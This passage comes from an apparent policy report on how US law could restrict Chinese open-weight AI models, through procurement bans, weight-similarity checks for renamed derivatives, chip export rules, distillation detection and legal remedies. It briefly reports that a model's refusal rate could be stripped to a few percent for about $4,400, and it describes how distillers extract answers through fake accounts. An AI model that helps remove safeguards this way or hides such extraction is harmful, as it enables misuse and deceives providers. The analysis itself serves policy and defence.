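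The evidence of unintended flaws is stronger. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. In a 2025 test of DeepSeek-R1's downloaded weights, the security company CrowdStrike found serious flaws in 19% of the code the model wrote for ordinary requests and in about 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training, but the flaws are just as dangerous if they are unintended. Users can protect themselves by reviewing the model's code as strictly as they would a stranger's, which is sensible with American models too.

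The committees also worry about attackers, but limits on business use would hardly affect them, as Amodei argued. Their report describes intrusions at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It also warns that someone could reduce the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

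### Government systems

A government needs little new authority to choose its own software. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. The defence act of December 2025 went further than banning an app and ordered the Pentagon to remove within 30 days AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it. The 8 December text of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was not yet law. Since a new defence act can amend an old one, contractors should compare the enacted version with the 2025 order before relying on either.

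Civilian agencies have a separate order from the Department of Homeland Security, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law gives suppliers considerably more procedural protection than Anthropic received in June. A council of agencies can recommend excluding a supplier, which receives notice and has 30 days to respond before the secretary decides. A federal appeals court can review the decision.

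*DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, though they can request exceptions. The order does not apply to national security systems. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, reports that the news came a couple of days after DeepSeek released its latest model. The timing seems to have been a coincidence, because the signed order gives its original release date as 24 July.

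It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which is loosely worded. The phrase clearly includes a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights, but read literally, it might also include a payroll program with no AI in it whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. An agency could never check that. The wording "products that contain or call a DeepSeek model, or a model fine-tuned from one" would cover the likely dangers and give inspectors something to look for.

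In another respect the order is too narrow, because it leaves agencies free to use Kimi, Qwen and GLM. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would have the same council list AI from China and other adversary countries, and agencies could use listed models only under an exception. The bill had not passed when he promoted it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), and it too will lapse on 3 January 2027.

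To verify compliance, an agency can search its software inventory and check its network records for connections to DeepSeek's servers. This works for the app and the hosted service. To find a downloaded copy of the model, the agency has to search its machines for weight files and ask suppliers what their products contain.

### Contractors and critical infrastructure

The standard contract clause for orders under the 2018 Act forbids contractors from supplying banned products or using them to carry out the contract. Contractors must check for new orders every three months and report any banned product within three business days of finding it. A contractor that answers falsely can lose the contract and owe damages under the law against defrauding the government. Such a clause relies mainly on suppliers' fear of being caught, because few contracting officers could inspect a model themselves.

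A drafter has to decide how much of the contractor's business the ban should cover. Part of the 2018 defence act forbids agencies to contract with companies that use Huawei equipment as a substantial part of any system, even one unrelated to the contract. Under a similar rule for models, Airbnb would have to remove Qwen from customer support for holidaymakers if it sold lodging to a federal agency. The House committees' proposal concerns federal contract work, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). That narrower scope seems right for models, because the danger to an agency comes from the software that handles its data or writes its code.

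No single regulator or contract covers critical infrastructure. Electricity companies, pipelines and banks answer to different federal bodies, some of which already set rules on suppliers and cybersecurity. Congress could give all of these bodies the same duty, or each could act within its existing powers. In either case, "high-risk functions" would need a definition, which should include a model that can open a circuit breaker but exclude one that drafts the power company's newsletters.

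Inspectors could check compliance with such a ban during the security audits that many of these companies already undergo. They would ask for a list of models with access to control systems, then compare it with the software running there. But a ban based on origin would not cover American models, which could make equally dangerous mistakes with the same access. Limiting what any model can do without human approval would protect the grid from both foreign and American models.

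### Disclosure

In November 2026 the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb was one of the companies officials had in mind. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

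The government would need a legal basis to require companies to disclose the foreign models they use. The Federal Trade Commission can punish a company for deceiving its customers, but this does not create a general duty to name every supplier, so a statute would be a safer basis. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, but a notice that called a model a security threat would be easier to challenge than one that only named it.

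A useful notice would state the model and version, who modified it, where it runs and what data it receives. One that reads only "we use Qwen" would embarrass companies without telling customers much, because customers would see the same words whether their messages stayed on an American server or went to China.

The committees' proposed AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components in a product, could hold these details. Some buyers already require similar lists for software. Security staff would benefit more than the public. If researchers found a serious flaw in one version of Kimi, a hospital could search its lists that afternoon instead of writing to 200 suppliers. The lists need not be public for this to work, which would also address the concern of companies that regard their choice of model as a trade secret. Because American models have flaws too, the lists should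 include them as well.

### How an inspector could recognise a modified model

Suppose an agency has banned Kimi models, and a company sells it a tool for reviewing contracts. To build the tool, the company downloaded Kimi weights, trained them further on legal documents and renamed the result. It lists the model as "proprietary", which is how Anysphere presented Composer 2.

The inspector should first ask for the training records, which should show which weight file the company started from, when it obtained the file and what it did next. An unmodified copy would have the same digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's contents) as the published original. The company's modified file won't match, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint.

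With access to the weights, the inspector can compare the models directly, starting with the number and size of their layers and the list of text fragments each model recognises. A match is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because a developer can copy another model's architecture without copying its weights. Thinking Machines, for example, largely copied DeepSeek-V3's architecture for Inkling.

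The weights themselves are much better evidence. Developers who train separate models start from different random numbers, so the weights in corresponding positions are almost unrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. The inspector can compare the two models' weights using cosine similarity, a score that is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. If fine-tuning shifts a layer in random directions by 5% of its overall size, the score is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999. For two unrelated layers of 10 million weights each, the score would normally be within about 0.001 of zero, so chance is not a reasonable explanation for a score of 0.999.

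A determined company could rearrange the model's internal units so that it works as before but its weights no longer match the original model's in a direct comparison. The inspector would then have to work out the original order, which is laborious but often possible.

If the company offers only hosted access and refuses to show the weights, the inspector can still send the model unusual strings of text and see how it divides them, or compare its answers with Kimi's over thousands of questions. This evidence is weaker, because a model that learned from Kimi's answers may sound like Kimi without containing any of its weights. A procurement rule should therefore give inspectors a right to examine the weights and treat refusal as a reason to end the contract.

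The rule must also define "derivative." Defining it as "any model whose training began from listed weights" would cover the contract tool, and an inspector could test for it. This definition would probably exclude Inkling, although some of Inkling's training text came from Kimi K2.5. A rule covering every model trained on the outputs of Chinese models would be nearly impossible to check, because such text is now all over the internet.

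### Liability for hosts

When Sharma described an executive order on hosting in September, he did not specify what "liable" would mean. The president could use emergency powers to forbid certain hosting transactions, with civil penalties of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. But giving victims a new right to sue would take a statute, which would also have to deal with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over material other people provide. It is unsettled whether that protection covers weights on a site like Hugging Face.

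Hosts also differ in whether they know which models are on their servers. A company that sells access to K3 by name knows it is running K3, but one that rents out bare servers may not know what its customers run. If both were liable, the second would have to search its customers' private files or demand assurances from every customer. A better rule would apply to companies that select and offer a model themselves, and to other hosts only after the government had notified them of a particular violation.

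In an afternoon, an inspector could check the companies that offer models by name, using their public catalogues and a few test requests. To find out which models customers run on rented servers, the government would need a tip-off or a court order.

The rule could easily make the data problem worse. If American hosts dropped K3, a small business without its own servers might open an account on Moonshot's platform in China. Its customers' data, which stayed in the country while Microsoft's cloud served the model, would then go abroad. To avoid this, a government would have to restrict the foreign service before the domestic one, or allow American hosts that isolate the model and keep records.

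### A general ban on import or use

Senator Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Wilful violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also forbid Americans to conduct AI research with many Chinese institutions. It has not passed and will lapse when the current Congress ends.

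An import ban is poorly suited to model weights because downloads don't pass through customs, and sharing a copy between Americans once it is in the United States is not an import. K3 has been on American servers since July, so the bill would do little about it unless a court interpreted "import" very broadly. To close the gap, Congress would have to ban possession or use and enforce the ban against students with laptops as well as companies.

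A ban on receiving published material is also open to a First Amendment challenge. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to make a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The First Amendment covers model weights less clearly than pamphlets, for the reasons discussed earlier, but the decision shows that the Constitution can protect American readers even when the author is a foreign government.

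The Commerce Department already has a more flexible power under a 2019 executive order. It can block or set conditions on dealings in information technology from companies subject to a foreign adversary if the dealings pose an undue or unacceptable risk. It apparently has not used this power against AI models. The order is based on the same emergency-powers statute as most sanctions, so the statute's exemption for informational materials could limit this power too.

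An earlier use of the power shows how hard it would be to apply to model weights. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States or updating existing copies, but did not penalise people who kept using it. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A weight file keeps working just as well without them, so stopping sales and updates would hardly affect it.

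The other example is a January 2025 rule on software in internet-connected cars. Carmakers must declare that their vehicles contain no covered Chinese or Russian software. Commerce exempted open-source software unless a company had modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result. A similar rule for AI might exempt a published Chinese model but cover a private adaptation such as Composer 2. That would be perverse if the American company had changed the model to make it safer, though the rule would at least apply to companies that the government can inspect.

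### What businesses would lose

DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang wrote in July that Kimi K2.6 combined with Anthropic's Fable 5 had beaten a pair of Anthropic models in an internal test, at lower cost. *因使用中国Kimi写代码，美国最大外卖平台 DoorDash 被调查* (杨, 2026) reports that the company was sending simpler tasks to Kimi. The example suggests that Chinese models do not always displace American ones, since DoorDash could afford to use Fable for difficult work partly because it did not use it for everything.

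*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers in early December to preserve this access, arguing that companies across many industries benefit from lower costs. The alliance's members have an interest in cheap models, but the House committees largely accept the point about price and quality. In the latest independent ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Until that changes, a company forced to give up Qwen would have to use a weaker open model or pay for a closed one.

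Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, replies that companies always neglect security to get a lower initial price. He has a point when a company's choice of model can harm others. If Airbnb's assistant gives a guest bad advice, Airbnb loses business, but if a power company's model fails, thousands of people who never chose it lose electricity. His argument therefore supports restrictions on infrastructure much better than restrictions on holiday bookings.

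Congress could also make American alternatives more attractive. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Companies would still be free to choose Chinese models, and the legislation would work slowly, if at all, unless American models improved.

### The Huawei comparison

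The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned against the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress then had to pay to remove it. It appropriated $1.9 billion in December 2020, but by 2022 the Federal Communications Commission had approved $4.98 billion in costs. The first appropriation covered only about 38% of that, and Congress did not provide the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. The removal is still unfinished, and *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese telecom firms kept footholds in American networks.

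The comparison is fair about delay, but buyers of Huawei's radio equipment needed the company for spare parts and software updates, which also gave it a possible way into their networks. Moonshot has no such connection to downloaded weights, and its customers depend on it only for future models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread adoption still gives Beijing leverage, which is plausible where companies build their plans around future Chinese releases.

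Replacing a model is also much cheaper. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost at once. Even on the very pessimistic assumption that all 25 of its model families needed four engineers for six months, the total would be $15 million at $25,000 per engineer per month. The continuing cost may matter more. If a replacement cost Airbnb an extra five cents for each of its assistant's 80,000 daily exchanges, it would pay about $1.5 million more a year. Unlike the cost of removing old radios, this expense can't be avoided by banning early, because it begins whenever the ban does.

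The chairmen have a stronger argument when they say that a model is harder to find than a piece of equipment. An engineer can drive to a tower and read the label on the radio, but a renamed model may be inside a product whose buyer has never heard of Moonshot. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for records of what each product contains. Companies can keep these records cheaply from the day they adopt a model, but may be unable to reconstruct them five years later, when the engineers who chose the model have left.

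## Restricting the inputs: chips, rented computing and distillation

A government concerned more about future models than current ones can restrict the inputs developers need to build them. A ban on Kimi in American offices, for example, would not stop Moonshot from training a better model next year. Two inputs are scarce for Chinese developers: advanced chips, whether bought or rented, and the outputs of stronger American models.

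Dario Amodei prefers this strategy to a ban. In the July statement that Anthropic published, he says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. Whether such models have open weights is irrelevant to him, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to China's army. Computing power largely determines how capable a model can be, and China makes few advanced chips, so he argues that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. Distillation weakens that limit because a developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs gets more out of each chip. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not past them.

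His second concern is misuse by criminals and terrorists, where he claims only an indirect benefit. He is right not to claim more. Slower training postpones a dangerous release without making it safer, delays harmless models just as much, and does not affect open weights from American or European developers. The controls in force until November also had limited success, since K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the British test ranges about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

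*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that regulating computing power is the only realistically enforceable option, because chips are finite and physically traceable while software costs almost nothing to copy. This is close to true for developers in Beijing but overstated for domestic developers, whom a government can order to test a model before release.

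### The rule on rented computing

Until November, a Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them abroad. Shipping such chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world already required a licence. But BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy the chips for its own data centre and sell Moonshot access to them.

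The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. A data centre that later takes on such a customer needs a licence when it does so. One that was already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. BIS cannot switch off chips that are already in a country such as Malaysia, so the threat of export restrictions works only on operators that want to buy more chips.

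"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 chips would take more than six years to perform the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations of the hypothetical training run described earlier. The same chips could run about 60 copies of Kimi K3. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent plenty of computing to serve customers, but not enough to train a leading model.

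The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several networked to work as one. A developer could apparently rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence. Training one large model that way would be hard, but the developer could use the chips for experiments or to prepare training data. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, is another weak point. The chips that rank videos can also train language models, so an operator would have to check what its customer is running.

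The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except to American-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. It formally abolishes the Biden administration's export category for model weights, which leaves computing as the main target of US export controls on AI.

BIS will decide applications from data centres case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many it refuses. BIS also reviews direct sales to China of chips such as the H200 case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes how this review replaced a presumption of denial in January 2026, on conditions that include safeguards against remote access. The November rule is an interim final rule, so it already applies, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

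### The chip bills in the defence act

Congress may take some of this discretion away. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks got the act into the Senate's defence bill in July. It would stop American companies from selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or comparable ones, to China and certain other countries for at least 18 months. The H200 belongs to the previous generation (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The final defence bill also includes the Chip Security Act, with its location checks, and the MATCH Act, which presses allies such as the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with America's. Beijing denounced all three in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

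The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and then needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The Commerce Department can still license Blackwell sales until the president signs the bill.

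### What the early reports support

The first reports of delays in China came on 26 November, a week after the rule took effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) and *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) draw on the same Reuters reporting, so neither independently confirms the other.

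| Reported claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and had not done so | Two unnamed people |
| Safeguards against distillation were partly to blame | One of the two |
| The new rule could push the release to early 2027 or later | The same person |
| Safeguards against distillation have slowed Moonshot | One unnamed person |
| Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more | Unnamed people, number not given |

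The claim about Moonshot is a forecast that assumes the company loses all its overseas computing, which had not happened. The rule requires licences, and Moonshot was trying to rent more capacity in Europe. Z.ai, Moonshot, Google and Meta did not respond to Reuters. The November rule is unlikely to explain why Z.ai missed a November target, because it was in force for only the last twelve days of the month. People close to a late project may also have an incentive to blame American restrictions.

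Later releases will test the forecast. Moonshot opened K3 to customers in July 2026, so K4 would arrive in January 2027 if the company keeps to its usual interval, and in July 2027 if the interval doubles. Comparing Moonshot with Z.ai could also help separate the two causes. Both face the same safeguards against distillation, but Z.ai has begun running its own data centre on Chinese chips, while Moonshot depends on computing rented abroad. If Z.ai recovers and Moonshot doesn't, the computing rule is the more likely cause.

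### How answers become training data

A developer that distils a stronger model, called the teacher, into its own model, the student, usually works in five steps.

1. It collects prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as 100,000 programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It discards bad answers by running code against tests, checking mathematical results or having another model score them.
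4. It pairs each remaining answer with its prompt, sometimes after translating or rewriting both.
5. It fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's answers.

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers as the text to predict. Training reduces the sum of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student assigned to each fragment of the teacher's answers. A fragment assigned a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the sum, and one assigned 50% adds 0.7. Closed services generally return only text. If they also returned the teacher's probabilities for every alternative fragment, the student could learn more from each answer.

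Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found distillation in wide use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers described how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce material in languages other than Chinese, then scored it and trained smaller Qwen models on it. The researchers published these methods openly, which suggests they were not extracting the data covertly.

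Distillation mostly reduces the cost of getting good answers to train on. Constantin reports that in September Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per answer and a price of $25 per million tokens, Moonshot would have paid about $1.2 million. Paying experts $10 per answer to write the same number would have cost $230 million.

But those answers would come to only 46 billion fragments, about a thousandth of the text in the hypothetical training run above. A developer still has to train the base model, so distillation helps it do more with its chips but doesn't remove the need for them. Accounts differ on how much distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese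 developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Telling extraction from ordinary use

A single conversation provides almost no evidence of distillation, because a student and someone trying to copy the model may ask the same calculus question. High volume is not proof either, since a company that uses Claude to answer its customers can easily send millions of requests a month.

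Patterns across accounts are more informative. A provider can look for accounts that share payment details, devices or network addresses but give different names, split one long list of questions among themselves, or all switch to a new model within hours of its launch. Requests for the full reasoning behind every answer are also suspicious, because customers normally need it only sometimes.

Even a good detector of fraudulent accounts will flag mostly honest ones, because fraudulent accounts are rare. Suppose 24,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. A provider should therefore respond to a flag with an identity check or a lower usage limit, and close the account only on further evidence.

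The provider can also look for traces in the finished student model, and open weights make this easier because anyone can test them. A student that calls itself Claude is weak evidence of distillation, since it could have learned this from Claude's answers on the internet. A pattern planted in the provider's answers is stronger evidence. Suppose the provider answers 200 obscure questions from suspicious accounts, choosing at random each time between two equally correct wordings. A model that never saw those answers should match the provider's choice about 100 times, give or take 7. One that matches 160 times almost certainly learned from them. The test would show that the answers reached the student, but the provider would still need account records to show who collected them and by what deception.

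### What the companies have done about it

Anthropic's September figure for Moonshot alone is higher than the 16 million exchanges it attributed to three Chinese developers together in February, though the two counts may overlap. OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning, which OpenAI does not show in full. The exchange counts come from the companies' own records, and outsiders cannot check how they decided who owned which accounts.

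A provider can refuse customers whose identities it cannot verify, limit the rate of requests and show only a summary of a model's reasoning. These measures also burden honest customers. An auditor may need the full reasoning, and a small foreign company may lack the documents needed for verification.

The Reuters report suggests that such measures work but lead developers to distill other companies' models instead. As OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's. Companies therefore have a strong reason to share what they learn about fraudulent accounts, so that a network banned by one cannot move to the next. No safeguard can protect an open-weight model from distillation, though, because a developer can download it, run it on its own machines and collect as many answers as it likes.

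### What a company would have to prove

Most of the available remedies predate language models. The table summarises what each would require under US law.

| Remedy | What the company must show | Who could feel the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The defendant accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | The account holder or the company it acted for, if it has assets within reach |
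| Account checks | Nothing in court | Any customer, including a reseller |
| Trade-secret law | A valuable secret, reasonable protection of it, and improper means of getting it | The extractor, and others who knowingly use the secret |
| Copyright | Ownership of a valid copyright and copying of protected expression | Anyone who copies, including an American host |
| Computer-access law | Access without authorisation and a loss of at least $5,000 | The person or company that gained access |
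| Information sharing | Nothing in court, but the companies must stay within competition law | Any customer of the companies that share |
| A new statute | Whatever Congress specifies | Resellers, hosts and others the statute names |

**Contract.** OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Mishcon de Reya considers contract the strongest theory in most cases but notes that terms of service do not bind anyone who never agreed to them. A developer that bought a dataset from a broker would have that defence, and a developer that used accounts opened by a reseller might have it too. A defendant could also argue that copyright law displaces the contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X Corp's claims against a company that had scraped posts from its site, partly because the claims would have given X something like a copyright in other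 people's posts.

A company that sells its model's answers would have the same difficulty as Treasury in calling them trade secrets. But in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could be an improper way to acquire the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A distillation claim could use the same argument, and it would be stronger for the model's hidden reasoning than for its ordinary answers. The defendant would respond that federal law allows reverse engineering, so the company would need to prove deception, such as opening accounts in false names.

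A trade-secret owner can also normally ask the US International Trade Commission to block imports made with a stolen secret. A 2015 appeals decision, *ClearCorrect v. ITC*, limits this power to physical goods, so the commission could not block downloads of a student model's weights.

Copyright is the weakest claim. US law requires a human author, which a model's answer usually lacks, and the labs' terms generally give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. A lab that sued would also have to explain why training on its model's outputs was infringement when it defends its own training on other people's books as fair use.

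The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits entering a computer system without permission. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), misusing access one already has generally does not violate the Act, so breaking a company's rule against distillation probably would not either. A company would have a better case against someone who used stolen passwords or kept opening accounts after being blocked and told to stop. Prosecutors could bring criminal charges too, but they could not expect China to hand over the accused.

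A civil judgment against Moonshot would be worth only what a court could seize, and Chinese courts might well refuse to enforce it. If Moonshot signs the revenue-sharing agreements it was negotiating with American cloud companies, a US court could seize its income from those agreements. An American reseller that knowingly supplied the accounts would be easier to sue than Moonshot or its customers.

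Developers can share information without going to court, but if leading developers agreed on whom to serve, they could violate competition law. They could reduce that risk by exchanging only evidence of fraud, such as payment details and network addresses, and deciding separately whether to close an account.

### What a new statute should cover

AsiaOne notes that distillation is not in itself illegal. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it to the US Commerce Department as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

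The letter of 24 July, which NVIDIA and Microsoft led, also defends distillation. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Google and Meta, describe distillation as a common way to improve, evaluate and validate models, and warn policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They concede that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns" and call for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address them, rather than sweeping restrictions. Amodei, whose company did not sign, agrees with that recommendation.

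The phrase concerns what developers unlawfully take from closed models, so people who quote it as a general answer to the dangers of open weights misread it. For the risks of open models, the letter proposes testing and protections tied to demonstrated harms.

A statute that follows the letter's distinction would punish deception rather than distillation itself. It could require proof that the defendant used false identities or evaded a block, collected answers systematically, and intended to train a model with them. It should not apply to a company that distils its own large model into a small one, or to a start-up that buys answers openly under its own name. If Congress instead made it an offence to break any provider's terms, a few closed developers could use the law to block competitors. To have an effect abroad, the statute would need to cover American resellers that supply the accounts,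 and to let courts freeze money that American hosts owe the foreign developer.

The objection that the closed labs trained on other people's work without asking is harder to answer. Mishcon de Reya points to the litigation over allegedly pirated books and finds that the industry needs to explain its complaint more fully. The objection does not excuse 24,000 fake accounts, but it should affect how Congress writes the law. A publisher whose website forbids scraping has much the same complaint against the labs as the labs have against Moonshot, so a statute that protected only AI companies' text would be hard to defend.

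Like sanctions for theft, all of these claims depend on how a developer built its model, not on how dangerous the model is.

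## Writing rules for specific harms

A harm-specific rule applies to a harmful act, or to a product or service that makes the act possible, whatever kind of model someone used. A forged sexual photograph, for example, hurts its victim equally whether the forger used an open-weight model, a closed one or an old photo editor. Legislators can write such a rule without defining open weights or naming a country, and it still applies after a model's weights are public. But it works only if authorities can enforce it against someone, either an offender within the law's reach or a company whose service the offender has to use.

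### A drafting procedure

1. Define the harmful act so that people can tell in advance whether they are about to commit it.
2. Find whoever can prevent it most cheaply, who may be neither the offender nor the developer.
3. Give that person or company a duty that an inspector can check, and set a penalty larger than the saving from ignoring it.
4. Read the rule three times, imagining an open-weight model, a closed model and no AI at all. If the result changes, find a reason for the difference or rewrite the rule.

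A 2004 federal law on smallpox shows the problems a loose definition can cause. It punishes anyone who makes or acquires the virus without authorisation with at least 25 years in prison, and it covers any derivative with more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) point out in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that this arguably includes the harmless virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA suppliers worried that they might be helping someone commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order, and in 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law.

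The penalty has to be larger if violators are less likely to be caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that screening orders costs a DNA supplier $200,000 a year, and that auditors have a one-in-four chance each year of catching a supplier that doesn't screen. Skipping the screening would save the supplier money on average unless the penalty were more than $800,000.

The last step catches rules that only look neutral. A duty to "monitor users for misuse" might apply to every developer, but developers can't monitor the users of downloaded copies, so it would effectively ban publishing weights. Placing the duty on companies that run a model for customers would treat the host of Kimi K3 and the developer of a closed model alike.

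### The case for regulating whoever provides access

Economists who study law call the party in the second step the least-cost avoider. If that party must pay for the harm, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and others don't spend more on worse precautions. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that firms providing access to AI models may often be in this position. Such a firm can see who opens accounts, how they pay, whether they hide behind proxies and what they ask, long before a regulator could.

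Stout also argues that if a government restricts open models while tolerating poor security at closed laboratories, it protects those laboratories from competition and gives them less reason to fix their own failures. A ban would also take cheap tools away from defenders. He doubts that a $200-a-month subscription can protect billions of devices, and thinks open models running locally may be the only affordable way to detect phishing and review security logs on that scale.

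The claim about access is strongest for distillation, Stout's main example, where the closed developer runs the service that the offender abuses. It is weaker for misuse of open weights, since a criminal can change hosts or run the model without one. The economic argument can still work if the drafter looks beyond AI companies, since most offenders need some other service to turn a model's output into harm.

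| Harm | What the offender usually needs | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images published without consent | A website or app that reaches other people | The platform, by removing the image |
| A pathogen built from synthetic DNA | A DNA supplier or a synthesis machine | The supplier or manufacturer, by screening orders |
| Computer intrusion | A flaw in the victim's system | The software maker and the system's owner, by fixing it |
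| Fraud or impersonation | A phone line, an advertisement and a way to receive money | Phone companies, platforms and banks |

### Sexual images made without consent

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The act immediately made it a federal crime to publish real intimate images without consent or to publish "digital forgeries" made with AI or other software, as Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder* explains. A forgery must show an identifiable person, and a reasonable viewer must be unable to tell it from a real image. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the offender meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum prison term is two years, or three if the victim is a minor.

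Platforms had another year, until 19 May 2026, to prepare. They must now give people a way to request removal of an image, and must take it down, with any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The duty covers sites and apps that provide a forum for material from users. According to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, it extends to nonprofit organisations but not to broadband or email providers. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

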